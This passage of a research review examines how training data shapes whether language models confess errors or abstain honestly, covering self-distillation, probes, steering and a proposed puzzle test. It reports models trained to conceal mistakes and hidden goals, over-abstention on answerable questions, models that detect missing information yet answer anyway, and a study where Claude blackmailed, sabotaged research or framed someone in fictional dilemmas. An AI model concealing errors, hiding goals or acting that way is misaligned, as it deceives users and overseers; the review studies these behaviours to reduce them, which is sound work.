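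In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li varied the source of the wrong answers in their training data. They asked GPT-4.1 each question from a multiple-choice test ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. One training set used wrong options the model had never chosen, and the other used the model's own wrong answers. Both sets covered the same 594 questions in the same format.

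To test each model, the researchers attributed a right or wrong answer to it, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. They measured discrimination, which is the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that always confesses scores zero. The model trained on foreign errors scored 48 points. The one trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the original GPT-4.1. It had learned something, since it still confessed when told only to defend its answer, but this did not hold under stronger pressure. The gap was wider on the secret-goal tasks, where only the foreign-error model reliably revealed its goal in reply to open-ended questions.

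Foreign errors also damaged the model's factual accuracy more. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 answers correctly, the foreign-error model was wrong 48% of the time and the own-error model 11%. (The post gives the original model's error rate as both 9% and "essentially 0%". The 9% may be because a model doesn't always repeat a correct answer when asked again.) Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the foreign-error method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

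### Why foreign errors transferred better

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations, and the results supported neither. One was that a model believes its own mistakes, so confessing them doesn't teach it to admit things it knows to be false. They compared training on the model's own errors that appeared in about 13% of samples with training on those that appeared in about 65%, using questions of similar difficulty. If belief were the obstacle, the rarer errors, which the model held more weakly, should have transferred better. Both sets led to about the same performance on the secret-goal test, far below that from training on foreign errors.

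The results don't fit the other explanation, that the own-error model had learned only to reject its own answers. If it had, it should have accepted wrong answers from elsewhere, but both models rejected 89% of them. The own-error model also rejected more of its own wrong answers, 47% against the other model's 27%.

Belief may still matter. The model almost never gives a foreign wrong answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of the model's near-zero belief in it. Li and colleagues also found evidence that belief matters, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When the confessions followed the answer key, honesty mostly failed to transfer. When they followed the model's belief, calling its usual wrong answer true and the correct one false, much of the transfer returned.

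That result fits the imitation gap, because a confession based on the answer key depends on information the model lacks. The model's own mistakes may involve more hidden information than mistakes from other sources, because it needs outside information to recognize them. One way to separate the effect of believing an error from the effect of having written it would be to instruct the model to answer falsely and then train it on those answers, since it would have written the errors without believing them.

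A third possibility is that foreign errors change the model more. Li and colleagues found that training on the false answers alone, without the confessions, cut the accuracy of the model's admissions from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The confessions then have to repair this damage, which Li and colleagues suggest produces larger updates and broader honesty. When they showed the model false answers without training it to produce them, most of the transfer disappeared. Training the model on its own errors requires little change, so the confessions would have less to repair. This would explain why the foreign-error model became more willing to confess but less accurate, though Chaurasia and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

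The two groups also use the same terms differently. Li and colleagues call the trained-in errors on-policy because the model has learned to produce them, while Chaurasia and colleagues call such errors off-policy because they came from outside the model. So "on-policy errors transfer better" and "off-policy errors transfer better" can describe much the same training method.

The comparison covers one closed model, mostly with a single random seed, and it tests confession, which means judging an answer already given, rather than abstention, which means judging whether to answer at all. Mixed-policy training also inserts correct solutions rather than errors, so it needn't reduce factual accuracy in the same way. Still, the own-error model failed when the setting changed, whereas the foreign-error model should have failed if foreign text by itself made honesty superficial, so off-policy data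 can't simply be equated with superficial learning.

### A teacher that has read the solution

In self-distillation, a model given a worked solution teaches a copy of itself that isn't given one. This changes the information available to the model while keeping the source of the training examples the same.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first measured how giving the teacher a solution changes what it writes. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, 100 mathematics problems that it sometimes solved. They counted how often it used ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

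| What the model read besides the problem | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers and tested it without solutions. On AIME24, a competition with 30 problems, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on answers written without a solution in view, and 20.2% after training on answers written with one. On MATH500, a broader test, the original model scored 92.2%, and the same two kinds of training lowered its score to 90.9% and 65.5%, respectively.

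The answers written with a solution in view were also much shorter, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing doubt from the effect of length. Kim and colleagues therefore ran GRPO with a penalty for using any of the ten doubt words, even in correct rollouts. Accuracy fell again, though less than under self-distillation. This is better evidence that losing doubt hurts accuracy, although the penalty also shortened the answers.

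Even when the student wrote its own answers, AIME24 accuracy fell by about 40% when a teacher with access to the full solution scored them token by token. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

### Losing doubt without a hidden solution

The same group ran a control in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They told models to reason without expressing uncertainty, gave them no solutions, and fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct answers. On AIME24, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter one from 50.0% to 30.0%. Removing doubt from the text can therefore be enough to cause the damage, even without hidden information.

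Three smaller or less capable models also scored lower, but only by two to four problems each. All the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt per problem. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that scores on such small tests can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds. The 32-billion-parameter model's loss of 11 problems far exceeds that, but the smaller losses are weak evidence of a real decline.

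Training on examples from other models can also make a model express more doubt. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 800 solutions from stronger reasoning models, which used "wait" about 77 times per solution. AIME24 accuracy rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in three models and fell in others. The models that improved had already assigned a reasonable probability to words such as "wait", while those that got worse had assigned them very low probability. In the models that improved, the other models' solutions encouraged the expressions of doubt that self-distillation removes.

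A model can express doubt without being honest. When reasoning models spontaneously doubted their work and rechecked it, their reasoning was wrong only about a quarter of the time on average. A model can also write "maybe" 180 times and then state a wrong answer firmly. But *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) traces overconfidence in distilled models to the information gap that imitation theory describes. The effect is stronger when the hidden information comes mainly from successful solutions, as it usually does.

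### A larger teacher with and without the solution

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separated the effect of which model is the teacher from the effect of what information the teacher has. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote all the training text itself. The table gives the student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

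| Teacher | Solution visible to teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student | Yes | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped when it had only the problem and did harm when it also had the solution. The gain was small, 2 points on 90 problems, but one would expect a loss if outside guidance itself caused the harm. At words that introduce a reconsideration, such as "wait", the teacher without the solution encouraged the student, while the teacher with the solution discouraged it, and a teacher that already has the answer has little need to reconsider.

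The harm isn't universal. Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing when Kaur and colleagues turned off its long reasoning during training and turned it back on for the test. In chemistry, self-distillation has made answers both shorter and more accurate, but Kim and colleagues point out that there were only six types of chemistry question and that the same types appeared in training and testing. When they trained on no more than 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly raised training scores, but the model did worse on new kinds of problem. Models seem able to do without doubt on familiar problems, but it seems more useful on unfamiliar ones, where they are also more likely to need to abstain.

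Giving the teacher a hidden solution may also help less than it appears to. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested Qwen3-4B on problems it had failed 12 times each. It solved 64.2% of them with the solution and 1.1% without. But with solutions in view, teachers of three sizes recognised only 13% to 25.5% of the passages that contained an error. They could replace a student's faulty reasoning more easily than recognise the fault. In the setting with the largest gains, where only the teacher reasoned at length, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 15.2 and 8.6 points more from a teacher without the solution than from one with it.

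*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an especially clear example of imitation. A student model whose teacher could see the solution cited a "reference solution" during the test, although its own prompt contained none. Zhang instead bases the training target on a teacher that sees only the first half of the solution, then adds the second half's influence with an adjustable weight. This reduced such shortcuts by 21.7% compared with using the whole solution directly, so most of them remained.

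### What a writer who knows the verdict leaves out

Someone who writes a reference trajectory for abstention usually knows in advance whether the question is answerable. Robert and Qader suggest that information hidden from the student is safe to use if the student can reconstruct it from its input when answering. Price puzzles meet this criterion, but questions answered from memory often don't.

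But training on answers written with the solution in view can harm the student even when the prompt is complete. It did in these experiments, where the mathematics problems also contained everything needed to solve them. The answers left out the work of finding the solution. A reference trajectory can therefore have the right verdict and valid steps but omit the checking that someone without the answer would need to do.

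ANCHOR's program avoids part of this problem because it explores the dead ends before the path to the answer. However, it never misreads a statement or goes back to check one. Suppose a model trained on its solutions overlooks the statement about eggs. It has learned from them to conclude that the BLT's price can't be determined, but not to reread the puzzle first, so it would confidently answer "Unknown" to an answerable question.

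Human writers may introduce another cue if they know the verdict, because they may express doubt only in solutions that end in abstention. The model could then learn to abstain as soon as it expresses doubt. A writer who didn't know the verdict might also express doubt in solutions that end in an answer, for example by remarking that the egg price seems to be missing and then finding it.

These are predictions, since Liu and colleagues didn't report how often their models expressed doubt or checked their work. Mixed-policy training may also limit the problem, because a rollout that includes hesitation and a rereading of the puzzle can still earn credit if its answer is right.

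A direct remedy is to have the demonstrator work without the verdict and keep only the solutions that a checker accepts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training on such answers lowered AIME24 scores by 3.8 points, compared with 34.6 for answers written with the solution in view. But at the success rates and lengths in the table of doubt words, each correct answer takes about 43,500 tokens to produce without a solution and 1,900 with one. The method also provides no demonstrations for puzzles that the demonstrator can't solve, and if the demonstrator is the model itself, those are the puzzles on which it most needs help.

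### Examples that give reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied whether demonstrations work better when they explain the behaviour. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and showed the assistant behaving well, but this reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

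The researchers then generated new responses to similar dilemmas, with an added instruction that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values. They removed the instruction before training. The best version of the instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%, and a larger training set reduced it to about 1%.

A much smaller and quite different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave carefully reasoned advice, worked equally well on the test. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test had not reduced misconduct on such audits. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its written principles, misconduct was 19%.

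The student never saw the added instruction either, but this did no apparent harm, perhaps because the instruction encouraged a way of reasoning that the student could use without it. A hidden solution, by contrast, lets the teacher skip reasoning that the student still needs.

The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, since rewriting a response can improve more than its explanation. It also concerns misconduct rather than missing evidence. For a price puzzle, the closest equivalent would compare a bare "Unknown" with an explanation that no statement determines the price of the eggs. The explanation would need to be true of that particular puzzle, because a stock sentence about insufficient information could become another surface habit.

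These studies separate three properties of a demonstration: its source, the hidden information used to write it, and the reasons given in it. ANCHOR doesn't vary these independently, because its demonstrations come from a program that has the answer path in advance and writes out why the search ends. A follow-up could use the same puzzles to compare the program's solutions with correct solutions the model generated with and without access to the verdict, and could include versions of each with the explanation removed.

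## Tests that tell imitated from grounded abstention

A high score on questions like those in training can't show why a model abstains, because every rule that gives the right replies gets the same score. To find out which rule a model learned, a tester has to change a question's evidence and its surface features separately, or intervene in the model's internal activity. Liu and colleagues did neither with their ANCHOR models. Experiments on other models show what such tests can detect and how they can mislead.

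### Rules that tie during training

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model with two competing rules by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 short replies to 375 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". Half the replies came from a character called Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other half came from Bob, who does the reverse. The fine-tuned model replied as each character about half the time.

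The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 with label A but fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions with label B. Testing only with label A would have made the training look successful. The original Gemma had scored 0.65, so training had mostly selected a character and taught the model little about the questions.

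The same thing happened with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the two labels.

A theorem in the paper helps explain this. It treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i$, which is the softmax of an adjustable logit $\eta_i$, and earns an average reward $r_i$. Gradient ascent on the mixture's average reward $\bar R$ changes each logit at the rate

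$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Policies that earn less than the maximum reward eventually lose all their weight. Among those that earn the maximum, the one that starts with the most weight widens its lead, because its weight multiplies its growth.

Suppose that at the start of training on price puzzles, a model uses three methods. In 40% of attempts it counts statements to decide whether to abstain, in 20% it traces the chain, and in the rest it guesses. Counting and tracing both earn full reward on the training puzzles. According to the equation, the ratio of counting to tracing grows from 2 to 1 at the start to 3.2 to 1 when guessing has fallen to 10%, and to 8 to 1 when guessing has fallen to 1%.

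Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader eventually gets all the weight, but the equation implies that it does. The changes in the logits sum to zero, so as the losing policies' logits fall without limit, at least one winning policy's logit must rise without limit. The difference $e^{-\eta_{\text{trace}}}-e^{-\eta_{\text{count}}}$ stays constant, which keeps the runner-up's logit bounded. If tracing sometimes makes mistakes while counting never does, tracing gets less reward and disappears even if it starts ahead.

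The researchers say the setup is artificial, with explicit labels and characters that announce their names. The theorem also adjusts only the weights of fixed policies, whereas real training changes the policies too. Under natural gradient ascent, another common method, the ratio between the top-scoring policies' weights wouldn't change. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can raise a score while removing the behaviour that the developer wanted elsewhere.

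For mixed-policy training, this suggests that worked solutions could help by putting tracing ahead early on, before counting and tracing tie for reward.

### When an extra option invites "Unknown"

The simplest tests change how a question is presented but not the evidence. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, updated October 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems and asked them whether each conclusion was true or false. The given facts always determined the answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems. On ordinary questions with four options, adding "Unknown" as a fifth lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

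When the third option next to "True" and "False" in a logic problem was an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", models chose it at a rate within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues argue that models may learn the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. But the third option in such problems usually means "undetermined", so the models may have sensibly guessed that the unrelated word meant the same.

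When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which models had abstained, the models were right about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models either worked out an answer or guessed, they could work out about 32% of the problems on which they had abstained.

The rest of the data suggest that the models abstained selectively. With "Unknown" available, they were right on about 91% of the problems they answered, so they mostly withheld their weaker answers. They also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of problems where that was the correct answer. The extra option seems to have made the models too ready to abstain while leaving them some ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

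The model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal a hidden answer when Ling and colleagues ran a classifier on the reasoning behind the mistaken abstentions. The classifier picked the correct answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite one in 37.4%, which is statistically no different from an even split. They don't claim that every abstention has a recoverable answer.

They also compared three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B. Adding the option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" in the last eight layers by 13.9 in the version with supervised instruction tuning, 4.7 in the base model and 0.6 in the version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. This is consistent with models learning the habit by copying examples, although the versions were also trained on different data. In the Gemma family, instruction tuning increased mistaken abstention in the smaller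 models but hardly at all in those with 26 and 31 billion parameters. ANCHOR's models are much smaller than those two, so the effect could matter for them. But the study didn't test mixed-policy training, so its results don't show how ANCHOR's models would respond.

### What a probe can read

Testers can also examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model reads a question. If a probe can use these activations to predict whether a new question is answerable, they contain information about answerability or about something correlated with it.

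*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how much that last possibility matters. On SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions tend to sound philosophical, probes on five models scored 0.97 to 0.99. The score is the chance of ranking a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one, so 0.5 is guessing. But a classifier that used no language model and saw only which words a question contained scored 0.87.

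Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Because both kinds of question come from the same forum, they are harder to tell apart by their wording. The word classifier fell to 0.59 and the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. Probes trained on SelfAware still scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, so they had picked up something besides vocabulary, but far less than the score of 0.99 suggested.

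A probe that detects missing evidence doesn't show that the model's reply depends on what the probe detects. The collapsed Datalog models kept bluffing even though a probe could still separate the puzzles with missing evidence from the others.

The same gap appears in written reasoning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain GRPO on problems with missing premises. After training, the model detected in its reasoning that something was missing in 77.8% of such problems but abstained on only 63.6%. It therefore detected the missing information and answered anyway in at least 14% of them.

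Gu and colleagues almost closed this gap by making the model declare whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and by rewarding replies that match the declaration. But a match doesn't establish what the declaration is based on, because a model could count the statements and then write a convincing declaration.

### Training examples chosen with a probe

A probe can also help choose training data. R-Tuning's labels, which depend on whether the model answers correctly, are noisy because some right answers are lucky guesses. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, fitted a probe to a model's activations on 10,000 trivia questions to predict which ones the model would get right. They applied the probe to other questions and kept the quarter with the clearest predictions. They then fine-tuned the model to answer the kept questions the probe classed as known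 and to say "I don't know" to those it classed as unknown.

The probe scored below 0.6 on the least clear questions, close to guessing, so labels there would have been unreliable. On a measure that combines keeping known answers and declining unknown ones, Llama-3-8B scored 77.1 on trivia, compared with 74.4 for R-Tuning. On science questions, which weren't in the training data, it scored 68.3, compared with 63.5. A much simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten tries or in none, did nearly as well. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2 on trivia, compared with 77.6 for the probe.

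A model may learn surface cues even when its training labels match what it knows. If a probe partly recognises topics, the questions it classifies most confidently may be those whose topics best predict the label, and training on them could strengthen the model's reliance on topic. A word classifier like Wagner's would help check for this.

The caution may spread too far. In a reading test, the version of the method that reads activations before the model replies cut wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 71.2% to 51.5%. The trained model abstained on the other 39.3%, although every passage contained the answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still cause over-abstention, and tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

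### Steering a model towards abstention

An experimenter has to change a model's internal activity to find out whether that activity affects the reply. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) did this in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, using pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For example, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. Other pairs contrast clear questions with ambiguous ones, or harmless requests with harmful ones.

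For each kind of pair, they took 64 examples and averaged the activations at the last token of the question. If $\bar x^{+}$ is the average for questions that call for abstention and $\bar x^{-}$ the average for their partners, the abstention direction is

$$\hat r=\frac{\bar x^{+}-\bar x^{-}}{\lVert \bar x^{+}-\bar x^{-}\rVert}.$$

Replacing the model's activation $x$ with $x+m\hat r$ while it processes a new question pushes the model towards abstention if $m$ is positive and away from abstention if $m$ is negative.

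In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding the direction made the model abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. Subtracting it made the model abstain less on all three kinds of question. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. Directions from unmatched sets of questions had weaker effects than those from matched pairs, which suggests that careful matching matters for internal tests as well as behavioural ones.

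Adding the direction also increased abstention on answerable questions, so it made the model more likely to abstain in general rather than better at choosing when to abstain. The three directions also partly overlap. For example, the model originally said that it couldn't recall a film character who doesn't exist, but after Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it invented an actress for the character.

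Steering is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the activity affects the reply. But it doesn't show what normally produces that activity. Either a missing link in the chain or a low count of statements could push a model along the abstention direction. The study also used only two small models and tested them on pairs built the same way as those used to find the directions.

### A test for a mixed-policy model

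Anyone with one of Liu and colleagues' models could test it on price puzzles, varying whether a link is missing independently of the number of statements. In the original data, answerable puzzles seem to have 15 statements and unanswerable ones 14. The test needs answerable and unanswerable puzzles at both lengths, all with 15 dishes.

Detaching a linked pair of irrelevant dishes from a complete puzzle gives an answerable puzzle with 14 statements. Deleting a link from the path to the target dish and adding a redundant statement elsewhere gives an unanswerable puzzle with 15. The redundant statement must connect two dishes whose prices already follow from the other statements, because an extra link among dishes whose prices are undetermined can close a loop of equations that fixes every price and makes the puzzle answerable again. A program should solve every altered puzzle to catch such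 mistakes.

A good second step is to restore the missing premise. After the model replies "Unknown" to a puzzle with 14 statements, the tester puts the missing premise back and removes an irrelevant statement to keep the count at 14. A model that traces the chain should now give the price. If the tester instead swaps one irrelevant statement for another, the model should still reply "Unknown".

These edits make the puzzles look unusual, and a model might abstain because a detached pair of dishes confuses it. A control puzzle can include both the detached pair and a redundant statement, so that it has 15 statements again and is still answerable. If the model also abstains on this control, counting isn't the explanation. A classifier given only words and counts should score close to 0.5 on the finished set. Otherwise, some other cue remains.

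The tester should then vary the wording and the reply options while keeping the evidence the same. They could paraphrase the statements, change their order, or ask for "cannot be determined" instead of "Unknown". Following Ling and colleagues, they could also offer two candidate prices, first alone and then with a third option that is either "Unknown" or an unrelated word. If the model abstains much more often on answerable puzzles when the third option appears, that would suggest a habit tied to the format.

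A model may be able to answer some questions about a document from memory. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) therefore filters out such questions before pairing the others with unanswerable twins. The same filter would suit a mixed-policy model trained on reading tasks.

Factual recall needs a different test because the evidence is inside the model. The tester could collect obscure facts that the model doesn't know and abstains on when asked, then divide them at random into two groups. The tester would then train the model on ordinary sentences stating the facts in the first group, with no questions or examples of abstention. A prompt that forbids abstaining would show which facts the model had learned. If its abstention is grounded, the model should start answering questions about the facts it learned and keep abstaining on the second group. If it abstains because of the topic,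 its abstention rate should change together in both groups.

The second group matters because any extra training can change how readily a model abstains in general. After the new training, the tester must also recheck both groups before deciding which questions the model should decline.

### Scoring the test

A suitable score is

$$S=P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{unanswerable})-P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{answerable}).$$

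A perfect model scores 100 points on $S$, and one that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random scores zero. $S$ also doesn't depend on how many of the test questions are unanswerable. The share of wrong answers is a poor substitute because withholding answers at random lowers it without improving any decision, as Zhang and colleagues note in their comparison of abstention methods.

Ling and colleagues' models would score 50.6 points on $S$ (85.1 − 34.5). ANCHOR's Qwen-2.5-3B could score anywhere from 31 to 92 on the original price puzzles, depending on how many of its failures were false "Unknowns". $S$ doesn't measure whether the prices are right, so a tester should report price accuracy separately.

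Suppose three models take the test. The first traces the chain but misreads it in 5% of puzzles, which reverses its decision about whether to abstain. The second abstains when it counts 14 statements and otherwise gives a price, inventing one if necessary. It miscounts in 5% of puzzles. The third traces the chain in 70% of puzzles and counts statements in the other 30%. The table shows how often each model abstains.

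| Puzzle | Correct reply | Traces | Counts | Traces 70%, counts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 statements, link present | Price | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 14 statements, link missing | Unknown | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 14 statements, link present | Price | 5% | 95% | 32% |
| 15 statements, link missing | Unknown | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| $S$ on the first two | | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| $S$ on the last two | | 90 | −90 | 36 |

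All three models score the same on the ordinary puzzles. On the altered ones, the tracing model keeps its score, while the counting model abstains on every puzzle it should answer and on no others.

The four rates also show how much each cue matters to the third model. With 14 statements, removing the link raises abstention by 63 points, from 32% to 95%. With the link present, going from 15 statements to 14 raises it by 27 points, from 5% to 32%. The ratio of these effects is 70 to 30, as expected. All four rates are worth reporting because a model could also abstain whenever a puzzle has 14 statements and trace the chain only when it has 15. Such a model would get nearly all the 15-statement puzzles right but would wrongly abstain on the answerable ones with 14.

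With 200 puzzles of each kind, chance could move $S$ by about 10 points either way, which is small compared with these differences. $S$ could vary more between training runs, since reinforcement learning can amplify a small early lead. A fair comparison would therefore train several models each with SFT, SFT followed by GRPO, the easy-to-hard curriculum and ANCHOR, and use the same puzzles for all four methods.

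The altered puzzles must also stay out of training. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used years as labels. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. Similarly, training on puzzles with balanced counts might remove the counting shortcut but leave other shortcuts in place.

The same four kinds of puzzle could also be used to test the model's activations. The tester would find one direction by comparing activations on puzzles with and without the link, keeping the number of statements the same, and a second by comparing answerable puzzles with 14 and 15 statements. Both would be measured just before the model writes its verdict, since it may not have found the gap until then. If adding the second direction to the activations on a complete puzzle makes the model reply "Unknown",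 and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the number of statements probably influences whether the model abstains.
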